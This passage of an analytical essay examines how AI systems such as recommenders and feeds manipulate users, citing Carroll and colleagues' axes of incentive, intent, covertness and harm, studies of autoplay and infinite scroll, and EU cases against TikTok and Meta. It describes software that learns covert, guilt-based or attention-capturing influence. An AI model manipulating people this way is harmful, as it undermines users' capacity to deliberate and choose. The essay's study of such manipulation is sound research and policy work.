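Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, asked how to test for this kind of manipulation and identified four axes along which definitions vary: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An early version of the paper also proposed a definition, which Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) quote in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. Under that definition, a system is manipulative if it acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human" intentionally and covertly. Because of the words "as if", the definition makes no claim about whether the software has a mind or what happens in it. The published version keeps the four axes but omits the definition.

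A system has an *incentive* for some behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes:

screen shown → Maria's guilt → upgrade (the reward)

The program's action can affect its reward through Maria's guilt, so the program has an incentive to affect how guilty she feels. A system that optimises over many steps also has more opportunities to manipulate, since a recommender can't make anyone addicted with a single recommendation.

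This method depends on drawing the right diagram, which is difficult when a person's beliefs are hard to separate from her preferences. A system can also have an incentive without acting on it, since it may never have learned the rewarded behaviour during training.

*Intent* is meant to fill that gap. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One way to test this is to change the situation and see how the system responds. If guilt stopped working on Maria and the program switched to flattery, its influence on her would look systematic rather than accidental. Another test, inspired by criminal law, is whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. Foresight is the hardest of these to establish, because researchers usually can't tell what a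 language model or a recommender "expects" to happen. They also haven't agreed on how much planning counts as intent.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask people whether they are aware, but people may be wrong about what the software does, and a leading question may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead measure how well people understand the system, for example by asking them to predict its behaviour, but even its engineers might do badly on this test. It is also unclear what people need to know to count as aware. Maria may know that a program chose her screen without knowing that it had tried 199 others. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one answer fits every context.

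Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. This test is manageable when the harm is an unwanted £36 payment. To apply it to a year of recommendations, someone has to choose what to compare them with, and the result may depend on whether that is a chronological feed, a rival's app or no app at all. Measuring how much people have changed doesn't solve this, because people change anyway and often for the better, as when a news feed keeps them informed. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The answers would come close to measuring what users prefer on reflection, but they may conflict with the interests of a platform that earns money from users' time.

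All these tests are easier with access to the real system, but companies have little reason to give outsiders access for research that might embarrass them. Researchers can simulate users instead, but they know too little about how preferences change to be sure real people would respond the same way.

### Objections and replies

Whether a method is covert depends on who is looking. A marketing student would see at once what the grandmother's photo is for, while a ten-year-old might not. Almost anything could play on somebody's biases, but covertness is still a useful idea because researchers can choose a group, such as thirteen-year-olds in their first week on an app, and find out what they understand. Doctors likewise measure doses of medicine, even though a dose that is safe for an adult can be dangerous for a child. A program can also use covert methods without aiming at secrecy, because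 a reward based only on sales doesn't discourage methods that customers can't see.

A more serious problem is that covertness may not be necessary for manipulation. Carroll and colleagues think it probably is, because they consider people who know about an influence to be persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The grandmother's photo seems to be a counterexample. Maria sees what the company is doing, resents it and pays anyway, but nobody has taken away her other options. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman treat covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation, which seems closer to the truth.

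Another worry is that a definition based on "as if" intent covers too much. It excludes a thermostat, which acts as if it wanted the room to be warm but doesn't try to change anyone. It's harder to exclude a maths program that orders exercises to build pupils' confidence without their noticing, because the program acts as if it were covertly trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can consent to influence, as a student does by asking for help to learn more mathematics. This is a good reply, but it means that "as if" intent and covertness aren't enough to show wrongdoing. The critic also has to show that the users did not consent or that the influence harmed them.

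Finally, calling software manipulative doesn't excuse the people who built it, though it can sound that way. Software can be manipulative without being guilty of anything, and its makers still have to answer for what it does. The photo company decided to reward sales, ran the tests and took Maria's money. Carroll and colleagues say explicitly that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), which is about chatbots, suggests looking for the missing intention in places such as the designers' aims and the purpose of the product. It also suggests asking what effects were foreseeable, as in the law of negligence. This last test suits automated design best, because a company that lets a program experiment on its customers, and rewards it only for sales, can foresee that it will sooner or later find something like the grandmother's photo.

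### What the definitions share

The definitions disagree about whether manipulation must be secret, involve false beliefs or be consciously intended, and none of the four requires harm. Scholars also disagree about whether manipulation requires a loss of autonomy. Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) that a fully autonomous person can still be manipulated.

The definitions share a concern with how the influencer chooses a method. A manipulator picks whatever gets the desired response, regardless of whether it gives the other person good reasons. The influence is also not accidental. The target can usually still refuse, although Klenk's definition is broad enough to include some coercion.

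This common core adds little to Klenk's definition, so it is easy to meet. The case for calling something manipulation is stronger if people can't easily see the influence, if it exploits a weakness, or if it leads to a choice they would reject on reflection. The most expensive plan, preselected in the hope that Maria won't look, can meet all of these conditions, and nobody has to settle the philosophical dispute to call it manipulation. A fair price comparison that the company kept because it sold well meets only the common core, and Maria would learn very little from hearing it called manipulation.

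Manipulation here means influence that fails to respect a person's capacity to deliberate and choose, which is close to Sunstein's wording. This definition covers the grandmother's photo but not the price comparison. It leaves some cases open, especially those like nagging, where people know exactly what is happening and give in anyway.

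## When capturing attention counts as manipulation

The photo company wanted Maria to make a single decision involving £36 a year, so anyone asking whether it had manipulated her could examine that decision. A video feed has no single decision to examine. Each clip lasts perhaps twenty seconds, and it makes hardly any difference whether she watches it, but 180 of them take an hour.

Most accounts of manipulation concern beliefs or choices, and Maria's evening of watching clips fits them badly. Nobody has to deceive her. She knows what the next clip shows, that another will follow it, and that the company earns money while she watches. She can't say which clip was the mistake, because skipping any one of them would have saved her only twenty seconds. The loss is the total time, which she never decided to spend. A critic may find no single recommendation manipulative, and therefore has to judge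 the whole session or the design behind it.

People also need attention to deliberate. *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* borrows a definition of attention as "the selective directedness of our mental lives", and points out that we can focus on only a small part of what we are aware of. While Maria is absorbed in the axe, she isn't considering whether to go to bed. Someone who holds her attention can keep her from considering the question at all, so they don't have to get past her judgement, as they would to change her beliefs.

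In *Autonomy of attention*, Kärki distinguishes two abilities that a feed could weaken. Agency of attention means deciding what to attend to rather than reacting automatically. Autonomy of attention means a person's second-order desires, such as wanting to be someone who reads in the evening, can change what she decides. Maria is not exercising agency if she scrolls without asking herself whether to continue. If she thinks "I should stop" and carries on, she has made a decision, but not the one she wants to make.

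### What each feature does to the decision to stop

Infinite scroll loads more posts whenever the user nears the bottom of the page. This removes what designers call stopping cues, moments such as the end of a newspaper when the reader has to decide what to do next. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer, 2024) compared, in a study of 30 people, an endless feed with one that made users react to each post before they could see more. People using the slower feed recognised more posts afterwards, which fits the idea that endless scrolling absorbs people and disrupts their memory. But reacting to a post probably makes it more memorable anyway, and most participants found the slower feed frustrating. *Scrolling in the Deep* (Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues, 2025) points out that users also get used to interruptions unrelated to what they are doing.

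Autoplay starts the next video automatically, so, as Michel and Gandon observe, a viewer has to act to stop watching rather than to continue. On Netflix, she has five seconds to intervene before the next episode begins.

Unpredictable rewards give users a reason to keep scrolling through dull posts, since the next one might be good. When users pull down a feed to refresh it, they may find something delightful or nothing new. Natasha Schüll of New York University told Euronews (2026) that social media platforms work much like slot machines in this respect. Mail is unpredictable too, but it comes once a day, while a user can refresh a feed every few seconds.

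Notifications reach people who have already stopped using a platform. A "phantom" notification, which doesn't match any real activity there, is deception, but a true one can also bring back someone who had decided to leave. Michel and Gandon add that people can accept all of an app's notifications almost without thinking, while turning them off takes several less obvious steps.

A streak counts how many days in a row someone has used an app or exchanged messages with a friend. Missing a day resets it to zero, so the longer the streak, the more a user loses by stopping. If the streak is shared with a friend, stopping also lets the friend down. Some apps add a virtual pet that cries or dies when its owner stays away.

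Personalised ranking makes the next item more appealing. In the two-selves model, that could mean the item offers more to the reflective self, pulls harder on the impulsive self, or both. *WatchLens* (2026) describes an experiment with 30 students on a purpose-built video site, where only the suggestions shown with each video differed. Sessions were longer when the suggestions resembled the current video than when they were more varied. The study was small, and it doesn't show which self was responsible for the longer sessions.

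Users seem to feel a difference between these features and others in the same app. Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, surveyed 120 American users, who mostly said that autoplay and recommendations weakened their sense of control and that search and playlists supported it. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, collected a screenshot every five seconds from 17 people's phones for a week and asked them each evening which sessions they regretted. They were most likely to regret viewing recommended content and comments. When they opened a social media app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else more than 60% of the time, but this raised their regret only slightly.

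Personalised ranking is the only one of these features that needs machine learning. A programmer could add the rest to a site that showed everyone the same videos.

### Counting the features on TikTok and Instagram

*ADDICT* (Wiesböck, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns the research on such features into a checklist. Vienna's Chamber of Labour (AK Wien) commissioned the study from the Institute for Advanced Studies, also in Vienna. The team reviewed 270 sources, identified 29 features and wrote 55 questions about them, such as whether users can reach the end of the feed and whether they lose a streak if they don't engage enough.

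Each answer gets a traffic light. Green means the feature is absent or off by default. Yellow means it is present, but users can switch it off or it isn't central to the app. Red means it is on by default and is either central or impossible to switch off. In November 2025, four researchers worked through TikTok and Instagram with an adult's account, from registration to deletion. TikTok got 44 red lights, 2 yellow and 9 green, and Instagram got 40 red, 5 yellow and 10 green.

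These totals are easy to misread because a red light records only that a feature is present, not how it affects users. Wiesböck and colleagues chose a qualitative method because they had no data for calculating each feature's risk. Yellow isn't a possible answer for 43 of the 55 questions. An app that requests permission to send push notifications gets a red light, which counts as much as the one for infinite scroll, even though users can refuse the request. The same is true of hashtags, group chats, and settings that let users block people or limit who sees their posts.

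The checklist is still useful to a regulator who wants to know which features an app has and which of them users can turn off. But it can't show that these features are manipulative strategies that companies use deliberately, as AK Wien (2026) described them in its press material. Louise Beltzung, who works for AK Wien and co-edited the study, was more careful at a debate reported by AK EUROPA (2026), the chamber's Brussels office. She argued that platforms, unlike nicotine, are not inherently addictive and could keep their users by offering good content. If she is right, whether a platform is manipulative depends on how it keeps its users.

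### Five tests

Five questions can help to tell manipulation of attention from merely being interesting:

1. Does the effect survive disclosure?
2. Would the user endorse the time afterwards?
3. Is stopping harder than continuing?
4. Does the system obey explicit requests that conflict with the user's behaviour?
5. Does it exploit a known vulnerability?

A researcher can test the effect of disclosure by telling users exactly how a feature works and seeing whether they use the app less. If they do, the feature relied on their ignorance, which is what Susser and colleagues mean by hidden influence. If they don't, the feature may still be manipulative, since many people know how slot machines work and keep playing.

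Asking whether users endorse the time they spent gets closer to their reflective preferences, but the kind of regret matters. Guo and colleagues distinguish regret about an outcome from regret about the process that led to it. Someone who picks a film and finds it dull regrets the outcome, while someone who watches four episodes without ever deciding to may regret the process even if all four were good. Regret about the process is better evidence of manipulation. According to research that Guo and colleagues cite, people regret actions more in the short term and inaction more in the long term, so a survey at bedtime may miss later regret about things they didn't do, such as learning the guitar.

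Comparing the effort of stopping with the effort of continuing is useful because it doesn't require knowing what anyone is thinking. Some difference in effort is innocent, because leaving any good conversation is harder than staying. A company becomes responsible when it makes leaving harder or removes an occasion to think about leaving.

An explicit request matters most when it conflicts with behaviour. A man may ask for fewer videos about cars and still watch every one he gets. If the software keeps showing them because he watches, the company is overriding direct evidence of what he prefers. If he made the request in a bad mood, he can withdraw it. Wiesböck and colleagues found that Instagram users could turn off personalised recommendations for only 30 days.

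The question about vulnerability goes back to the philosopher Joel Rudinow, who in 1978 defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. A weakness has to be more specific than a liking for good stories, or every storyteller would be a manipulator. It could be a child's poor sense of time, a gambler's compulsion, or tiredness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Michael Cholbi's observation that people whose resistance to temptation has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values.

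### Hard cases

The table gives my judgement of a typical version of each case. A yes counts towards manipulation.

| Case | Depends on ignorance | User rejects the time later | Stopping is harder than continuing | Overrides explicit requests | Exploits a known vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping novel | No | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Lively teacher | No | Rarely | Yes, but because of school rules | No | No |
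| Casino without clocks | Partly | Often, after losses | Yes | Depends on the casino | Yes |
| Language app | No | Not while she is learning | Slightly | Not if she can drop the streak | Only at her request |
| Feed of dieting videos | Partly | Probably | Yes | Yes, if she asks and it continues | Yes |

Capturing someone's attention isn't necessarily manipulation, even if they regret it later. A thriller can keep a reader up until two in the morning, and she may regret it at work the next day. But she knows what cliffhangers are for and may have bought the book because of them. The book also has chapter breaks and an ending, and it can't adapt to her when she gets tired.

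A lively teacher uses jokes and suspense to hold the attention of pupils who aren't free to leave. These methods would still work if she explained them to the pupils, and she uses them to draw attention to something worth learning. But if she kept the pupils alert by falsely warning them of a surprise test, she would be manipulating them, however much they learned.

The casino is a better comparison for a feed. Disclosure might change little there, because gamblers know where they are and many have heard about the missing clocks. But the owner has still removed something people use to decide when to leave, and some of the customers have a gambling problem. An endless feed likewise removes the bottom of the page. The comparison is imperfect, because a phone usually shows the time and the user can put it down in a second.

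The language app is harder to judge. Its user knows that her enthusiasm will fade, so she chooses an app with streaks because she wants to be hooked. Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want* argues that second-order desires can reshape the choices people face, for example when they uninstall an app or mute its notifications. She is also reshaping her choices, but by adding a reason to use an app, and the streak helps her do what she wants on reflection when she doesn't feel like it. However, her consent can lapse. After 400 days she may be doing the easiest lesson just before midnight, only to keep the streak and without learning anything. If she can drop the streak easily, she still has little to complain about. If the app shows her a sobbing cartoon animal when she tries, the company is now using the streak against her. The same feature can be acceptable at one time and manipulative at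 another, so a checklist of features won't detect the change.

In the last case, a fifteen-year-old lingers on dieting videos and her feed fills up with them. The software has only a record of how long she watched, and would have responded the same way to videos about axe restoration. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation require an intention or attitude that nobody can identify in many cases like this. That is a fair objection to calling the first evening manipulation. The objection is weaker once the company knows that some of its teenage users have eating disorders and that its recommendations can feed them, because the company could stop treating lingering on such videos as a request for more. Suppose she then asks for fewer of them, keeps lingering when they appear, and gets more. This is the clearest of the five cases, since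 the company has her considered view and is acting against it by a method that works because she is unwell.

### Measuring regretted time

Some of these judgements could rest on measurement. For example, a video company could turn off autoplay for a randomly chosen half of its users and ask all users each evening which videos they regret watching.

| Average minutes a day | Autoplay on | Autoplay off | Difference |
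|---|---|---|---|
| Regretted | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Not regretted | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Removing autoplay cuts viewing by 20 minutes a day, of which users had regretted 15. They regret three-quarters of this extra viewing, compared with a quarter of what people watch without autoplay. Because the company assigned the groups at random, it can conclude that autoplay causes the extra viewing and that most of it fails the endorsement test.

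The result doesn't show that autoplay is manipulation, since a tin of biscuits on a desk might produce the same pattern of regret. It also doesn't show that everyone would be better off without autoplay. An average of 15 regretted minutes could mean an hour for one user in four and nothing for the rest, who would lose a convenience. Even for the user who loses an hour, mild regret about 15 minutes might matter less than 5 minutes of real pleasure. The result also relies on people's own accounts of their evenings, so it has all the problems of surveys.

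*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) followed 76 fairly heavy American users for 10 to 17 days, half with autoplay on and half with it off, using Netflix viewing records that the participants supplied. Turning autoplay off reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day relative to the control group and shortened sessions by nearly 18 minutes. Both groups watched more than they had over the previous six months, perhaps because the study put Netflix on their minds, so viewing with autoplay off rose by less rather than falling below its usual level. The records also don't show whether people were watching or asleep in front of the television.

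The pause between episodes grew by 24 seconds. One participant said that having to start each episode made them notice how many they had watched, which is what a stopping cue is meant to do.

The experiment did not measure regretted minutes, and its survey results were mixed. Beforehand, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. All of them had autoplay on, but 62% did not like content to play automatically. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned it off planned to turn it back on, often because it was convenient. About a third planned to leave it off, so the default had been wrong for them, at least.

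Autoplay is a simple default setting, but it may hold people's attention at least as well as years of progress in machine learning. Aridor and colleagues found that about two months of improvements to Netflix's recommender raised the number of days on which subscribers watched something by 0.21%. They cite an estimate that returning to the standard algorithm of ten years ago would lower that number by 4%. The comparison with autoplay is rough, because the autoplay study measured minutes rather than days and had a small sample of 76 people. But those participants had been watching only about 50 minutes a day before the study, so the effect was large relative to their usual viewing.

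### Temptation, habit and addiction

One objection is that feeds, like the biscuit tin, may only tempt people, and temptation is not manipulation. On this view, the company offers something enjoyable, some people use it more than they think wise, and they could delete the app at any time.

Some of what feeds do is ordinary temptation. A funny video tempts people as a biscuit does, and making funnier videos is no more manipulative than baking better biscuits. But someone eating biscuits still has to decide whether to take another, whereas infinite scroll and autoplay work partly by removing the occasions for such decisions. People who give in to temptation act against their own judgement. Someone who never considers whether to stop has made no judgement to act against, so carrying on is not weakness of will.

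Even when people do act against their judgement, the company may be manipulating them. Noggle argues in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* that manipulative pressure works only through mistakes of this kind. Until a video company sees figures like those in the made-up experiment, the sceptic can fairly reply that the company isn't trying to cause mistakes, because it earns as much from a minute that users enjoy as from one they regret. If the company sees such figures and still keeps autoplay on by default for the sake of the 20 minutes, it is knowingly relying on mistakes for 15 of them.

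The Hamilton Project, a policy group at the Brookings Institution, describes an experiment that measured habit and self-control separately. Researchers paid some participants to use social media less, and these people kept using it less after the payments ended, which is a sign of habit. Others received a tool for setting daily limits, and 89% used it although nobody required or paid them to, which suggests that they wanted help with self-control. Only the second finding gives much support to the charge of manipulation, because habits can form without anyone being wronged. People who run every morning, for example, do so partly because they ran the day before.

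Addiction is different from manipulation. A person can become addicted to something that nobody designed to be addictive, or lose an evening to a manipulative design without being addicted. Heavy use is also a poor sign of addiction. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users and obtained usage data from 107 of them. Those whose answers suggested addiction watched more and returned throughout the day, but the researchers found it rather difficult to identify them from usage alone.

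A company may therefore do wrong by fostering addiction even if "manipulation" is the wrong word for it. Bhargava and Velasquez argue in *Ethics of the Attention Economy* that social media addiction raises ethical concerns that alcohol and cigarettes do not. Courts can also hold a company liable for negligence without deciding whether it manipulated anyone. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), a US jury has found two major social media companies negligent for designing addictive platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

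## How European law defines manipulative and addictive design

A regulator that accuses a company of manipulation has to prove every element of a legal definition, and the company can appeal. Two European Union laws already contain such definitions. The AI Act bans certain uses of artificial intelligence, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms. In autumn 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, which are not yet law. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), these proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create duties.

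### Whether a feed breaks the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. To use it, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. An AI system uses a subliminal technique, or one that is "purposefully manipulative or deceptive".
2. The technique aims to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
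3. As a result, the person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Maria's photo company would probably not meet the last condition. Even if the picture of her grandmother is a manipulative technique and she would never have paid without it, £36 a year is hardly significant harm.

A video feed is also hard to fit under the first point. Maria can see every clip, so nothing is subliminal, and the feed need not deceive her. The remaining category is "purposefully manipulative", which under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban is broad enough to cover a system that learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it. But the regulator would still have to show that an endless stream of videos is manipulative and not just popular.

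The word "informed" is also hard to apply to infinite scroll. Maria knows what she is watching and what will follow it, but the design removes the point at which she would decide whether to keep watching. A regulator could argue that she can't make an informed decision if the question never comes up. That reading stretches the wording but isn't absurd.

Causation is easier to test, with experiments like the one that turned off autoplay for some Netflix viewers. But these experiments measure average effects, so they can't show what any particular viewer would have done.

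Harm is probably the hardest element to prove in a case about an ordinary adult's feed. The AI Act's preamble includes harm that accumulates over time, but a year of slightly wasted evenings may still not count as significant harm. A fifteen-year-old whose feed fills up with dieting videos has a stronger case. Article 5(1)(b) might also cover her, since it applies to AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The regulator would not need to show a manipulative technique under that provision, but would still have to prove distorted behaviour and significant harm.

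### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the DSA is easier to breach. Online platforms may not design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. A regulator does not have to prove harm, and the preamble covers designs with either this purpose or this effect.

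Autoplay and infinite scroll are clearly parts of an interface, but ranking is less certain because the DSA deals with recommender systems in separate articles. Under those articles, platforms must explain the main criteria their recommenders use, and the largest must offer a version that does not rely on profiling.

A bigger obstacle is that Article 25 does not apply to practices already covered by EU data protection law or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law on how businesses treat consumers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The directive concerns "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy something or cancel a contract. The law firm Osborne Clarke considers addictive design only partly covered by the directive, because urging people to stay online longer does not in itself make them take a transactional decision.

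Because of this uncertainty, a platform can tell the regulator enforcing the DSA that continuing to scroll is a transactional decision, so Article 25 doesn't apply, and tell a consumer authority that it isn't one. The two arguments contradict each other, but each authority has to rebut the one it faces before it can assess the design.

Article 25 doesn't apply to Maria's photo company. The article covers only online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that spread users' content to the public, and the company only stores her pictures.

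### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission has based its cases on Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under these articles, it has to show that a company failed to assess a systemic risk properly or failed to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against it. It does not have to prove that the company manipulated anyone. The listed risks include serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being, and the preamble cites interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions as an example.

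So far the European Commission has issued preliminary findings, which set out a suspected breach before the company has replied. Its press release of 6 February 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, listed infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system as addictive features. The Commission said that some of these features put the brain into "autopilot mode" by constantly "rewarding" users with new content. It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. According to the Commission, users could easily dismiss TikTok's time-management tools, and its parental controls required time and skill from parents.

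The Commission wants TikTok to change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective screen-time breaks (including at night), and adapting its recommender system.

On 10 July the Commission made similar findings about Instagram and Facebook. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimising formats such as reels could lead to excessive use. The Commission also found that teenagers could easily dismiss even the time limits Meta switched on for them by default. NYU Tandon's *Facebook and Instagram's 'Addictive Design' May Violate European Law, EU Commission Finds* says the Commission cited a report by researchers at NYU Tandon and Northeastern University, who found that 66%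 of Instagram's safety tools for young people either didn't work or were too hard to find.

The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The last demand goes furthest, because Meta could meet the others without changing its ranking formula. A less engagement-oriented recommender would presumably have to rely less on signals such as viewing time and more on what users say they want.

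The third case concerns what the feed contains. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November, describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. This is very similar to the case of the dieting videos. A "not interested" button is a safeguard only if the software gives a tap on it more weight than the hours of viewing it has learned to treat as a sign of interest.

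The Commission says it drew on the companies' internal documents and data, their answers to its questions, published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. Outsiders have mostly seen summaries of this evidence, so they can't easily judge how well it separates the effect of autoplay, for example, from that of everything else in the app. The Commission's wording about TikTok is cautious in places, as when it says research shows that such design "may lead to" compulsive behaviour.

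TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). Meta has the right to inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a final decision in any of the three cases. If it confirms its findings, it can fine each company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

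### Is the legal basis clear enough?

Julian Morgan thinks the Commission may lose in court. In *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), he argues that an authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to have known what it had to do. The DSA does not define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay. A company could not learn from the duty to "assess and mitigate" risks that it had to turn autoplay off. The Commission can issue guidelines on particular risks and has used a similar power for the protection of minors, but it has published none on addictive design in general.

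Morgan's objection is strong against the specific remedies but weaker against the complaint about risk assessment. A company that must assess risks to minors' well-being can work out for itself that it should check how many of them are watching at two in the morning, especially when it already has the data.

He also doubts that the Commission needs to win. The Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a fine in its case against X. At that pace, it would decide the first TikTok case around July 2027 and the Meta case around December 2027, with years of appeals to follow. Meanwhile, it can use its preliminary findings to negotiate design changes. That might help users sooner, but the negotiations would happen mostly in private, and nobody outside them would learn what the law requires.

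In Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026), Nina Baranowska and Gianclaudio Malgieri propose a clearer test with two parts. A regulator would first look for "attention abuse", based on how long people spend on a service, their loss of control over that time, and the intensity of the content and their reactions to it. It would then ask whether the design damages people's autonomy, emotional or mental health, or participation in social life.

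This test doesn't require a diagnosis of addiction, and a platform wouldn't fail it just because people use it heavily. But Baranowska and Malgieri set no thresholds, so regulators would have to decide how much lost control is too much, and companies would have to guess where that limit is.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet agreed to it, and its rules would apply 12 months after it entered into force.

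Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. Its wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. It would therefore cover Maria's photo company.

An annex would also blacklist ten dark patterns, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A regulator would only have to prove that a company had used one of them. This approach is sensible because philosophers disagree about whether asking Maria every day until she gives in is manipulation, and a blacklist lets the law ban the practice without settling the question.

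Continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision" under Article 3(3), so a regulator acting against a free service would not have to show that anyone had paid for anything. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, regard this as codifying an interpretation of the present directive that has emerged over the years. Osborne Clarke's narrower reading suggests that codifying it would be useful.

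It would still be unclear which decision the regulator should examine, since Maria doesn't decide separately to watch each clip. Before the proposal came out, the DSA Observatory (2026) argued that rules aimed at individual decisions cannot deal adequately with designs that wear people down over time. A regulator could avoid some of this difficulty by treating the whole session as the decision and comparing how long people stay with and without autoplay.

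Article 17 deals directly with addictive design, covering features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. It would not ban these features. Companies would mainly have to let users turn them off, as Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, explains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026).

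The words "compulsive" and "excessive" are easy to criticise. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission cites no clinical evidence that these features cause it, and that the definition might cover books and television. The point about books is a good one, because "excessive" needs a standard. The proposal would be easier to defend if the standard were the time users themselves meant to spend. A thriller could still keep readers longer than they intended, so the definition also has to specify methods, such as removing the places where people would naturally stop. The lack of a recognised disorder matters less, because a law can protect people from losing time they wanted for something else without treating them as ill.

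### Who has to find the switch

Domínguez de Olazábal mainly objects that an off switch leaves users to disable these features themselves. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn them off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, with companies offering confusing settings and then blaming the EU for the annoyance.

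The Netflix autoplay experiment gives her some support. Most participants had left autoplay on although they did not like it and Netflix had a setting to turn it off. If autoplay had been off by default, those who wanted it would have had to change one setting, which seems a small inconvenience for sparing the others a search through the menus.

Her survey evidence is weaker. In the Commission's consultation, 58% preferred addictive features to be opt-in, but that figure covers only respondents who already supported EU action on addictive design. People who answer such consultations are also unlikely to be typical users.

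Article 29 of the proposal would guard against hidden switches by banning any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. A company that put the autoplay setting six menus deep, or turned it back on after every update, would risk breaking this rule. But EU law already requires companies to make withdrawing consent to data processing as easy as giving it, and that requirement has not worked well for cookies, which are often still hard to refuse.

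Companies might also use the switch as an excuse. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether the general ban on manipulative interfaces could still apply to a feature covered by Article 17 when users can turn it off. If not, Article 17 might protect some designs that would otherwise be illegal.

The proposal may also miss people who are vulnerable only briefly. Article 5(3) would let an authority judge a practice from the viewpoint of people in a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair their judgement. This test covers more than age or disability, and Sibony and colleagues welcome it. But it would probably not cover someone who is merely tired at midnight, when an endless feed is hardest to leave.

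### The KIDS Act

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. It includes age limits for social media accounts, but its design rules would protect every user under 18. The proposal needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

Its Article 9 is stricter than anything in the Digital Fairness Act:

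| | Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | KIDS Act, Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | All consumers | Users the company has not established to be over 18 |
| Features named | Autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks, certain AI interactions | Autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, rewards for posting, pressure to return regularly |
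| Main duty | Let users switch the features off | Avoid designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 6% of worldwide turnover |

The words "intended or likely" mean that a regulator could rely on either a company's plans or the probable effect of its design. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, reports that platforms would also have to submit compliance plans to the Commission and any new product or service to an independent auditor. The Commission wants platforms to prove that they are safe, and these requirements would shift much of the work of gathering evidence to them. In cases like the one against TikTok, the Commission had to assemble the evidence itself.

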